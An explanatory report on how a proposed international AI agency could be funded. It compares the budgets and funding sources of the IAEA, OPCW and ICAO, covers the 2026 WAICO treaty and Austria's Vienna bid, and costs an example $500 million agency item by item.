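# How to fund an international AI agency

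## Where an international AI agency's money could come from

An international AI agency is a proposed organization of states that would set common standards for advanced artificial intelligence, test the most capable models, and check that governments and companies keep their agreements. Some proposals would also have it spread the technology's benefits to poorer countries. As of late 2026, no agency with all of these powers exists, although heads of government are calling for states to consider one. A group of states led by China has founded an organization to do some of this work.

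*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reports that plans for an international AI agency from researchers, policymakers and industry leaders often neglect funding, though some call for a total budget of more than $100 billion. This omission matters because the source of the money affects what the agency can do. For example, if an inspectorate depends on yearly donations from the states it inspects, its director has to consider whether publishing an unfavorable finding will reduce the next year's donations.

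The worked figures are for an imagined agency, called the example agency, that monitors, inspects and tests on a budget of $500 million a year.

### What the agency would do

Setting standards is probably the cheapest task, since it takes a secretariat, expert committees and many meetings. Any state or company can use a finished standard whether or not it helped pay for it, so none has much reason to pay alone, which favors dues that all members owe. Companies that will have to follow the standard might pay more readily, but taking their money risks capture, where an organization serves its funders or those it regulates instead of its mandate.

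Testing costs more because the agency needs specialists, access to the models, and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI). The cost also varies from month to month with the number of major releases. But if a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) must pass the tests before it can release a product, the agency can bill that developer.

A government that hides a data centre will not pay for the inspection that uncovers it, and a government that dislikes a finding should not be able to cancel the next inspection by withholding money. Inspectors also need training and equipment long before anyone requests an inspection. Funding for inspections therefore has to come every year, from many payers, on terms that no single payer can change.

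Benefit-sharing can expand or shrink with its funding more easily. An agency can train 200 officials this year or 2,000, depending on what donors give, and a shortfall would reduce the training without stopping it. Voluntary money therefore suits this work. The UN Secretary-General's *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025) sets out options for financing AI capacity-building with voluntary money, taking account of a proposed global fund for AI. The Secretary-General argues for the spending on the grounds that countries without the capacity to build and use AI may end up only as consumers of systems designed elsewhere, or as suppliers of resources for them.

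### The kinds of money

An *assessed contribution* is the fixed share of an organization's agreed budget that a member state owes under the founding treaty. A table called the scale of assessment sets each member's percentage. The regular budget is the spending that members approve together and cover with these contributions. If the example agency paid for everything from its regular budget, a member with a 2 percent share would owe $10 million a year. A new body can base its scale on an existing one. UNCITRAL, the UN Commission on International Trade Law, has modelled the dues of a planned advisory centre for investment disputes on the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027.

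A *voluntary contribution* is money that a government or other donor chooses to give and can stop giving. If a government gives the example agency $10 million to spend anywhere in its programme, that is *voluntary core money*. If the government requires the agency to spend it only on testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, it is *earmarked money*. Organizations often keep voluntary income separate from members' dues. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) keeps it in its World Fund, which its members created by resolution in 2004 and which the Director General runs with the help of a management committee. Budget officers call all income outside the regular budget *extrabudgetary funding*.

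Companies can also pay, through levies or fees. A *levy* is a compulsory charge on a company or an activity to fund a public purpose. A 1 percent levy on $50 billion of developers' revenue would cover the example agency's whole budget, and each developer would owe its share whether or not the agency examined its models. A *fee* is a charge for a specific service, such as an audit, and only the company that receives the service pays it.

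*Contributions in kind* are useful things given instead of cash, such as an office, seconded staff, computing time or access to a model. They usually come from host governments, whose support varies widely. Wildlife and Countryside Link, a British conservation coalition, compared the headquarters arrangements of several bodies, including some set up under environmental treaties. One had 80 percent of its accommodation costs covered. Another paid below-market rent and only a fifth of its repair costs. A third sat on land donated by the host government, and a fourth received half of its budget from its host. Three bodies in the United Kingdom, including the International Whaling Commission, received nothing towards their location costs.

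One treaty can combine several sources of funding. For example, Article 8 of UNCITRAL's statute for the investment advisory centre provides for members' contributions, fees for services and voluntary contributions.

### Three questions for any source

A designer can judge every funding source by whether the money arrives, who can stop it, and what the payer gets for it, and no source does well on all three.

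A legal duty to pay makes money more likely to arrive. The World Health Organization (WHO) takes both assessed and voluntary contributions, so China's record there allows a comparison of the two with the same payer. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) describes China as the organization's biggest assessed contributor, with voluntary donations that remained low in 2025. The WHO's scale of assessment sets how much China owes, while Beijing decides how much more to donate. But the duty to pay binds only members, and China became the biggest assessed contributor after the United States had left. Members can also pay late, which leaves the organization with arrears, or deliberately refuse to pay, which is called withholding.

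UNCITRAL's planned advisory centre would have three streams of income: membership contributions, fees and gifts. The planners' budget models cautiously assume that membership contributions cover the entire budget, in which case the centre could operate without fees or gifts. The centre's governing committee may revisit that assumption.

How easily an agency's funding can be stopped depends on how few members supply it, as well as on the law. If one member supplies 40 percent of the example agency's income, a single vote in that member's parliament puts $200 million at risk, but if forty members supply 1 percent each, it takes forty such votes to put the same amount at risk. With levies, the decision belongs to the legislatures that have authority over the companies.

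What the payer gets is the hardest of the three to see from outside. *Follow the Money*, a chapter on the financing of treaty secretariats, treats governments as principals who delegate work to a secretariat as their agent, and argues that observers can track changes in that relationship through programme and budget negotiations. The chapter also draws on the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore, who warned against assuming that states simply dictate to international organizations. A large payer therefore has leverage, but its share of the budget is a poor measure of how much the staff will do what it wants.

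Applied to an AI agency, the questions give roughly these answers:

| Kind of money | Does it arrive? | Who can stop it? | What does the payer get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Falls due every year, but some members may pay late | A member that withholds or leaves | Membership and a say in the budget |
| Voluntary core money | Only while the donor wishes | Each donor | Goodwill and informal influence |
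| Earmarked money | Often for one project or a fixed term | Each donor, project by project | A choice over what the agency works on |
| Levy | Rises and falls with the industry, once laws impose it | Legislatures with authority over the companies | No individual service |
| Fee | Follows demand for the service | Companies that can do without it, or states that stop requiring it | A test or certificate, and perhaps a lenient one |
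| Contribution in kind | Depends on the building, staff or compute being usable | The host or supplier | Prestige, jobs and closeness to the staff |

### The September statement and the Austrian bid

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government released a joint statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. The signatories included Friedrich Merz for Germany, Mark Carney for Canada, Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission, and the prime ministers of Singapore, Australia, the Netherlands and Spain. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they want companies to submit their models to mandatory tests before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.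 Finally, they ask UN member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The initiative came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members pay assessed contributions towards its nuclear inspections. He may have been thinking more of the IAEA's powers than of its funding. Neither Stanciuc nor Anews reports any proposal for who would pay.

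The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the two largest economies, the signatories would have to split the cost of the example agency among a much smaller group, and they could not directly impose a levy on the American and Chinese companies that train most of the leading models. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which adds the cost of serving the states that can least afford to pay.

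Austria wants to provide the building. Chancellor Christian Stocker and State Secretary Alexander Pröll have announced a plan for an international AI centre in Vienna under UN auspices, and Pröll presented it at a virtual meeting of nearly 30 nations called by the leaders of Finland and Norway. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* describes a centre where governments, scientists and businesses would study the risks of complex systems and develop safety standards. It could also serve as a technical oversight and testing authority modelled on the IAEA, which is already based in Vienna. Geneva is the most promising rival site.

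The bid comes with no source of money, and the Austrian foreign ministry intends to negotiate the centre's mandate, structure and financing in 2027. Competition between hosts may improve the terms. When Australia sought the secretariat of a treaty on albatrosses and petrels in 2004, for example, it offered free offices and other support for up to six years, according to WCL's comparison. But free offices would cover only a small part of the costs of an agency that has to pay for inspectors and large amounts of compute.

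States in the UN General Assembly also disagree about whether to create an independent body or expand an existing one, and the choice has financial consequences. When UNCITRAL's members discussed the investment advisory centre, they considered making it a subsidiary organ of the Assembly, a specialized agency or a related organization, and heard that some articles of the statute, including the one on financing, might need to change to match. Austria's negotiators will probably have to settle the agency's structure and financing together.

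### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China and its partners are further along. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental organization based there. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the aims as international cooperation, global governance, and the development of AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. The ministry also uses the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard formula in Chinese diplomacy that doesn't specify who contributes or how much.

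Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia were among those that signed on the day, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 30 and 31 July, according to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a notice from the state broadcaster CCTV. These eight brought the total to 37, and by November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

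China ratified the agreement on 6 November. The decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, published in Beijing Daily (北京日报) as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), has a single operative sentence and does not reproduce the agreement. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to turn WAICO into a functioning body, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, as the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

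Russia has also accepted the agreement. According to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, the Russian government published a decree accepting it on the official legal portal and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has joined. It is less clear when the agreement takes effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of the agreement in one sentence and of the Russian decree in another.

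Klerk.ru also reports that the Russian foreign ministry has published the agreement, but searches in English, Chinese and Russian did not find the text. Official and press accounts give no budget, no scale of assessment and no list of what China will provide in Shanghai beyond the seat itself, so WAICO's funding arrangements remain unconfirmed. The finance article is probably on an official treaty or legal portal, which would be the first place to look for anyone who wants to use WAICO as a precedent.

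WAICO's declared functions, as listed in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*, include better alignment of technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source development. Published accounts of its work do not mention inspections or compulsory tests of models. An organization of that type can start small and grow as it receives gifts. China has by far the largest economy among the members named so far, so it would probably pay most of the bill if contributions were based on national income, and might well do so if they were purely voluntary. In either case, Beijing could stop most of the money.

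### The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN already has a smaller AI body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 (*Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*) contains the panel's terms of reference. It also covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all member states can discuss the subject.

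The searches also did not establish which budget supports the panel. If the money comes from the UN's regular budget, every member state pays a share through the UN scale, including states that may dislike what the scientists write. If it comes from gifts, the panel depends on governments and other donors that choose to keep funding it. Resolution 79/325 is the place to look for the funding rule, and the UN's programme budget and the panel's accounts would show what has been paid.

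The next session of the Global Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the year Austria plans to negotiate its centre's financing. In the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the participation of all countries gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder. Agreement would be particularly hard to reach on a proposal to divide a bill among them.

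## What the IAEA, OPCW and ICAO cost and who pays

Three organizations are most often named as models for an AI agency. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialized agency, sets standards for civil aviation and audits how well states apply them. The example agency's $500 million roughly equals the IAEA's regular budget and is about five times that of either the OPCW or ICAO.

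The IAEA and the OPCW budget for two years at a time in euros, and ICAO budgets for three years in Canadian dollars. The table therefore compares 2026 alone and gives each agency's total for its full budget period in a separate row. Most of the figures come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) for the IAEA, the OPCW's budget decision (2025), and ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025).

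The US dollar figures assume that a euro is worth $1.15 and a Canadian dollar $0.72. These rates are rounded and are for comparison only. The IAEA and ICAO collect part of their dues in US dollars. In their budgets, the IAEA counts each of those dollars as one euro and ICAO counts each as one Canadian dollar, so only the rest of the dues needs converting.

| | IAEA | OPCW | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
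| Regular budget, 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million | CAD 120.1 million |
| Same, in US dollars | About $500 million | About $95 million | About $98 million |
| Whole budget period | €884.2 million (two years) | €164.9 million (two years) | CAD 376.6 million (three years) |
| Members | 180 | 193 | 193 |
| Staff | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 566.5 posts |
| Extrabudgetary and other money, per year | €129.1 million expected for technical cooperation; a further €187.6 million sought | Total unconfirmed | About CAD 15 million in voluntary contributions, plus staff and premises in kind |
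| Share of regular budget for verification or audits, 2026 | 39% | 40% | 9% |
| Largest payer | United States, 25% | United States, 22% | Unconfirmed |
| Second-largest payer | China, about 19.2% | China, 20.2% | Unconfirmed |

The budgets for 2027, the second year of the two-year cycle, are less settled. The G-77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries, noted in February that the IAEA's draft update for 2027 left the approved programme and nominal budget unchanged. In May the EU (2026) was ready to support the draft as it stood. The OPCW's Executive Council took a decision on a draft 2027 budget on 7 October 2026, according to *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the organization's papers.

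### Inspectors and laboratories at the IAEA

Much of the IAEA's budget pays for work other than inspections. Nuclear verification takes €171.4 million of the €436.1 million operating budget for 2026. Nuclear power, nuclear techniques for development, and safety and security take another €139.0 million. Managing the technical cooperation programme costs €31.1 million, and policy, management and administration cost €94.6 million. Adding a proportional share of that last amount to verification would bring the cost of the inspectorate to about €219 million a year, or half of the operating budget. For an "IAEA for AI" that only carried out inspections, that figure is a better starting point than the full budget.

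Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors visit to check the declaration against what is there, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Laboratories analyse samples. This work requires specialist staff, travel and a lot of equipment.

The IAEA's workload is also largely outside its control. The amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards have reached a record, and the IAEA expects both to grow quickly if governments keep their promises to triple nuclear power capacity. As the EU pointed out, the agency has legal obligations under its safeguards agreements, so it can't stop visiting some plants when money is short. An AI agency with a treaty duty to inspect every data centre above a certain size would be in the same position, and its workload could grow faster because data centres take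 less time to build than reactors.

Verification costs an average of about €950,000 for each of the 180 member states. This figure is of little use to a planner, because a country with dozens of reactors needs far more inspection than a country with none. Cost per facility would be a better guide, but calculating it requires a current count of the facilities under safeguards.

The IAEA funds its larger purchases differently from its salaries. Its regular budget, which comes from members' dues, provides €6.0 million for major infrastructure in 2026. The agency lists a further €28.2 million of capital needs that have no funding, and it will seek donors for them. An AI agency that had to buy its own compute could easily end up depending on donors for the equipment its testers use, because a large one-off purchase is an obvious thing to leave out of the budget when members want low dues.

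The IAEA planned a 2026 budget of €758.9 million for all its activities. The regular budget covers 58 percent of this, and 17 percent is for the technical cooperation programme, which helps members use nuclear science in fields such as medicine and farming. The remaining quarter is for work that had no funding when the budget was drawn up, and the agency may receive less than it hopes for. The EU complained that nuclear security in particular relies too heavily on money from outside the regular budget.

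### The OPCW after the stockpiles

The OPCW is best known for verifying the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, a job it had finished by 2023, according to a news item on the destruction of the American stockpile in its *Working together for a world*. Its 2026 budget is still €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification.

Most of the inspections the OPCW now plans are at ordinary chemical plants. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, subject to checks, and the OPCW approved 210 inspections under that article for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Dividing the whole verification chapter of its budget by these numbers gives an average of about €158,000 per inspection in 2026 and €142,000 in 2027. Dividing its entire budget gives about €395,000 and €340,000.

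Neither average is the cost of a single inspection. The verification chapter also covers work other than Article VI inspections, which makes the first pair of figures too high, but it leaves out administration, which makes them too low. The chapter grows by about €963,000 in 2027, while the number of inspections rises by 31. If the whole increase paid for the additional inspections, each would cost about €31,000, a fifth of the average. This suggests that most of the money goes to maintaining a trained inspectorate, however many sites it visits in a given year.

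When the Executive Council discussed the draft, India regretted the cut to 210 inspections. It argued in *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters* that the OPCW could carry out the usual 241 without increasing its budget. This suggests that an AI agency should set the size of its inspectorate first, because once the inspectors are on the payroll, a year with few inspections is nearly as expensive as a busy one.

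The OPCW's work in Syria is funded from a different source. In November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW and Syrian teams visited eight undeclared locations that might have belonged to the former chemical weapons programme, and took 15 samples at three of them (OPCW, 2026). At one location, a sample taken in August 2025 had already tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, so the January team collected four more. Laboratories designated by the OPCW analyse such samples, so the organization doesn't have to do every analysis itself.

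The OPCW's search for weapons that governments never declared is the part of its work closest to what many people want from an AI inspectorate. Routine visits to declared plants have guaranteed funding, but the members decided that voluntary contributions should be the main source of money for this search, as far as that is sustainable. They put €438,498 of unspent income from 2023 into a new special fund for Syria and agreed to consider in 2026 whether the regular budget should add more. They also declared that the fund sets no precedent.

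These gifts vary a lot in size. The OPCW's news pages record a little over €10,000 from Czechia, about half a million euros from the Netherlands and €5.35 million from another donor. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists a Danish gift of more than €800,000 in November 2026. Some of the money is earmarked, such as Czechia's gift, which was for assistance and protection related to Ukraine.

The OPCW's 2026 budget includes €1.75 million for cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security, partly because demonstrators forced their way into its headquarters in December 2021. An agency with access to unreleased AI models would probably need to spend a larger share of its budget on security, since more people would want to steal what it holds.

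### ICAO leaves certification to states

ICAO's standards cover almost everything in civil aviation, including pilots' licences, aircraft airworthiness, aerodromes and accident investigation. National authorities, not ICAO, license the pilots and certify the airlines and aircraft. ICAO audits whether each state can oversee its own aviation industry.

ICAO's audits are cheap. In 2026 it budgets CAD 7.4 million for its safety audit programme, which monitors states continuously, and CAD 3.0 million for the equivalent security programme. Together they take less than 9 percent of the regular budget and cost about CAD 54,000 per member state. These figures probably exclude shared services such as translation and computing, but the total would still be small even if those services doubled it.

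ICAO audits 193 national aviation authorities, however many aircraft are flying. When an airline buys another hundred planes, its national regulator does the extra inspections, and ICAO doesn't need to hire more auditors. The IAEA, by contrast, has to send its own inspectors when a new facility comes under safeguards. Growth in air traffic does create work for ICAO, but mainly because drones, cyberattacks and other new problems require new standards.

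Writing those standards also costs ICAO less than it might, because more than 600 experts from around the world serve on its panels, study groups and taskforces. ICAO has fewer posts than that, and they take up 83.4 percent of its regular budget, at an average of roughly CAD 185,000 each per year.

Aviation safety is still expensive overall, because each state has to pay for its own regulator or charge the industry for it. The audits help only if a state can correct the weaknesses they find, and a poor state may need help to do so. ICAO runs assistance projects with money from governments and other outside sources, and its regular budget for 2026 includes CAD 3.9 million for the goal it calls "No Country Left Behind".

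An AI agency built this way would audit national AI regulators and leave them to test models and supervise developers. It could cost about as much as ICAO if the relevant countries had competent regulators. A harder problem is that ICAO's division of labour suits rules that governments want their companies to follow better than it suits limits on governments themselves. A government generally wants its airlines to be safe, so it has good reason to let its regulator do the job properly. But if the worry is that a government is secretly training a dangerous model, other countries can't rely on that government's regulator, and an audit of the regulator would not reassure them.

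ICAO earns a larger share of its own income than the IAEA or the OPCW. Dues supply 88.9 percent of its three-year regular budget, compared with 96 percent of the OPCW's in 2026 and nearly all of the IAEA's. Most of the rest of ICAO's regular budget comes from a business that sells publications, data, licences, training and events. ICAO expects this business to take in CAD 33.0 million in 2026 and to contribute CAD 8.9 million of that to the regular budget. If sales fall short, the working capital fund covers the gap first, then the member states.

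Between 2022 and 2024 ICAO also received support in kind, with about CAD 28 million a year in the use of premises from host states and CAD 10 million in staff paid by others. Voluntary contributions added CAD 15 million a year. Together these equal 44 percent of the 2026 regular budget. ICAO's financial statements cover more than the regular budget and show revenue of CAD 340.7 million for 2025, nearly three times as much. Much of the difference is probably money that passes through ICAO to projects in member states. Comparisons between agencies therefore depend on which total is used.

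### The two largest payers

The OPCW sets its members' dues using the UN's scale of assessment, adjusted for its slightly different membership. Under the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025), the United States owes €17.6 million and China €16.2 million, together 42.2 percent of all dues. Japan comes next with 7.0 percent and Germany with just under 5.8 percent. Tuvalu and the other members at the minimum rate owe €800 each.

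The IAEA depends a little more on the United States for its funding. Its draft *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets a base rate of 25 percent for the United States, the state with the highest UN assessment. Most other members' base rates are slightly below their UN percentages, and China's is about 19.2 percent. Final bills differ somewhat from these base rates because the IAEA divides the cost of safeguards under a special rule.

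ICAO's Assembly approves a separate scale, and its two largest shares for 2026–2028 remain unconfirmed.

On either of the other two patterns, the United States and China would together pay between $211 million and $221 million of the example agency's $500 million. If the signatories of the September 2026 statement founded an agency without those two governments and copied the OPCW's scale of assessments, they would have to raise more than two-fifths of its dues elsewhere.

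### What has happened to the budgets in real terms

All three organizations have been working under some form of *zero nominal growth*, which means that members pay the same amount as before and the agency has to cover any rise in prices from the same budget. The milder rule, *zero real growth*, lets the budget rise only with inflation. The current budgets show clearly enough that purchasing power is falling, but a full ten-year comparison would need each agency's past budgets, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates.

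The IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but members settled on zero nominal growth. This removed a price adjustment of 3.8 percent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. The loss is about €17 million in the first year and €34 million in the second, because the second year lacks both years' increases. The IAEA found savings of €4.4 million, less than a tenth of that amount.

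A short budget freeze may be bearable, but the losses compound. An agency whose budget is frozen for ten years while prices rise 3.8 percent a year would lose 31 percent of its purchasing power. The IAEA's loss should be smaller, since members raised its 2023 budget to offset part of the high inflation. The EU still warned that successive budgets without growth amount to real cuts and will eventually affect the agency's work. Late payment makes matters worse. More than half of the members had not yet paid their dues at the time of one EU statement to the agency's board (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*).

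The OPCW's assessed contributions are due to rise by only 1.1 percent between 2026 and 2027, and the organization expects to have enough unspent income to cancel the increase if members agree. The United States supported zero nominal growth in its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The number of inspections drops from 241 to 210 in 2026, a 13 percent cut in the service that members pay for, although India's objection suggests that the budget did not strictly require it.

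ICAO's three-year budget has grown by 5.3 percent in nominal terms but fallen by 6.2 percent, or CAD 22.2 million, in real terms. The budget covers little more than half of the CAD 703.5 million that ICAO estimates its full business plan would cost. Repeated budgets without nominal growth, followed by high inflation between 2023 and 2025, have already led to the loss of experts in accident investigation, aircraft noise certification and public health emergencies. They have also reduced ICAO's capacity to give developing countries on-site help. Members agreed to pay an extra CAD 18.9 million for 2026 to 2028 as a one-time contribution, and planning for the 2029 budget will start from a baseline that excludes it.

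## Estimating the budget of an AI agency

A planner can estimate the cost of an AI agency from the budgets of organizations that do similar work, or by listing the agency's tasks and pricing each one. The first method is quick but gives a very wide range. The second produces the example agency's $500 million budget, although some of the assumptions behind that figure are weakly supported.

### Analogies with existing organizations

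In October 2024, Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organizations and used them to estimate the yearly cost of six kinds of AI organization. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, is towards the low end at about $10 million a year. The International Space Station is at the high end, costing its member states $3 billion a year.

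| Function | Curl's estimate, per year | Where the analogy is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | The IPCC relies on volunteers and reports every five to seven years. AI reports would need more frequent updates and paid experts |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | Governments may prefer to cooperate through national institutes that they control |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | Few countries build nuclear weapons, but many companies and governments develop AI |
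| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Different sectors need different responses, so existing bodies would need some of the money |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | AI companies may outbid governments for compute and talent |
| Benefit-sharing | $1–10 billion | Access to a model can cost less than vaccines, but internet connections for poor regions could cost far more |

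The example agency enforces standards, and its budget is at the top of Curl's range for that work. The IAEA's regular budget is also at the top of that range, while the OPCW and ICAO each spend less than $100 million. A planner who knows only that the agency will enforce standards can therefore misestimate its budget by a factor of ten.

Curl suggests that an agency could make enforcement manageable by regulating only the most capable models, which about 40 well-resourced companies develop. This might also protect those companies from new competitors. The agency could instead regulate hardware, but American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate the supply chain, and their governments have little reason to hand control to an international body.

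His range for joint research looks too high for some projects. By his own figures, the planned National AI Research Resource in the United States would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, spends $30 million a year on compute and still produces leading research. Research on AI risks can also be cheaper than other AI research, because it often involves testing or adjusting an existing model instead of training a new one.

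Comparisons with other international agencies are least helpful for estimating costs specific to AI. Aviation and chemical weapons agencies don't usually compete with AI companies for inspectors, and they don't need to rent large amounts of compute. A planner has to estimate an AI agency's salary and compute costs from the work it would do.

### The example agency, item by item

| Item | Yearly cost | Share of budget |
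|---|---|---|
| 600 staff at $250,000 each | $150 million | 30% |
| Compute and model testing | $150 million | 30% |
| Inspections and equipment | $75 million | 15% |
| Secure facilities | $75 million | 15% |
| Administration and reserve | $50 million | 10% |
| **Total** | **$500 million** | **100%** |

The $250,000 is the full cost of employing someone, including pension and allowances, so the average salary would be lower. The first line includes inspectors' salaries, so the inspection budget covers only travel, instruments and laboratory work.

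### What national institutes spend

The nearest existing equivalent to the agency's testing department is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful models before their release. In its research plans, the British science ministry allotted AISI £66 million (about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound) for 2025/26 and £60 million (about $81 million) for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The ministry intended the later amounts to maintain current operations, so they left little room for growth.

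A year later the government pledged AISI an additional £120 million in the autumn 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the period the money covers is unconfirmed. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, AISI would have a total of £100 million ($135 million) a year.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. Congress had allocated it $10 million, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026) asking for more money. NIST wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 financial year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The increase would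 pay for tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological threats, among other things.

Congress has considered other amounts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that an AI bill he had co-written would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Within a few months, American officials and legislators had proposed figures for the same office that differed by a factor of five.

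The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so it has legal powers that AISI lacks. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* reports that the EU announced 38 more posts in July 2026. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, or about $53 million.

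A budget of $500 million would be about six times AISI's before the latest increase and 50 times CAISI's current allocation. But none of the three institutes has to run a worldwide inspectorate, and AISI can share buildings, security clearances and other services with the rest of the British government. A new international agency would have to set most of that up for itself.

### Staff and pay

Transformer reports that AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. Its £66 million budget, which covers everything it does, including compute, comes to about $356,000 per employee. An agency with 600 staff and the same spending per head would cost $214 million. The example agency has $350 million for staff, testing and administration, which is nearly two-thirds more than that.

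The number of staff is plausible for an agency that both tests and inspects. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Office needed at least 200 people in its safety and compliance units alone. The average cost of $250,000 is harder to judge, because public bodies pay much less and AI companies pay much more.

A financial statement in the register of the Council of the EU estimates that the AI Office needs 53 posts for its new enforcement tasks, 15 of which it would fill by moving existing staff. At ordinary public pay, these posts would cost €5.8 million in 2027, an average of about €109,000 ($126,000) each. The five permanent officials would cost €188,000 each, and the other 48 staff, mostly on contracts, about €101,000 each. ICAO's average is similar, at about $133,000 per post.

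Technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The AI Office has advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes. Transformer calls this decent pay for an academic but nothing compared with what those companies offer.

The example agency could pay its technical staff more than its other staff. If 36 percent of its staff were technical, as at AISI, it would have 216 technical employees and 384 others. Spending $130,000 on each of the others would use $50 million of the $150 million, leaving about $460,000 for each technical employee. This is far above normal public pay, but less than half of what many of them could earn elsewhere.

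Some people will accept that difference in pay. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, and the AI Office recruited Simon Möller from Google. AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates, which helps, and it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. The AI Office hires only EU citizens, faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and can take several months to appoint someone. Member states would probably press an international agency to balance nationalities too, and higher salaries would not shorten the hiring process.

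### Compute and testing

The $150 million for compute and testing has the least evidence. Curl cites an estimate by the US Chamber of Commerce that an AI audit can cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars, and uses $200,000 in his calculation. At that price, the example agency could do 750 audits a year. Curl counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, so the agency could audit each one every three weeks.

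That would be far too many if the agency only had to carry out audits, but a corporate audit is a poor guide to the cost of testing whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon. Specialists may have to design the test, run it many times because the model's answers vary, and compare the results with what human experts can do. The budget provides about $3.3 million a year for each of the same 45 companies. The full cost of such an evaluation for a frontier model is unconfirmed, so it is hard to tell how much testing this would pay for.

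AISI's budget suggests that useful testing is possible for less than $150 million. If its 250 employees cost an average of £100,000 each, which is only a guess, £41 million (about $55 million) of its 2025/26 budget was left for compute, research grants and everything else. That would be enough to support 90 technical staff.

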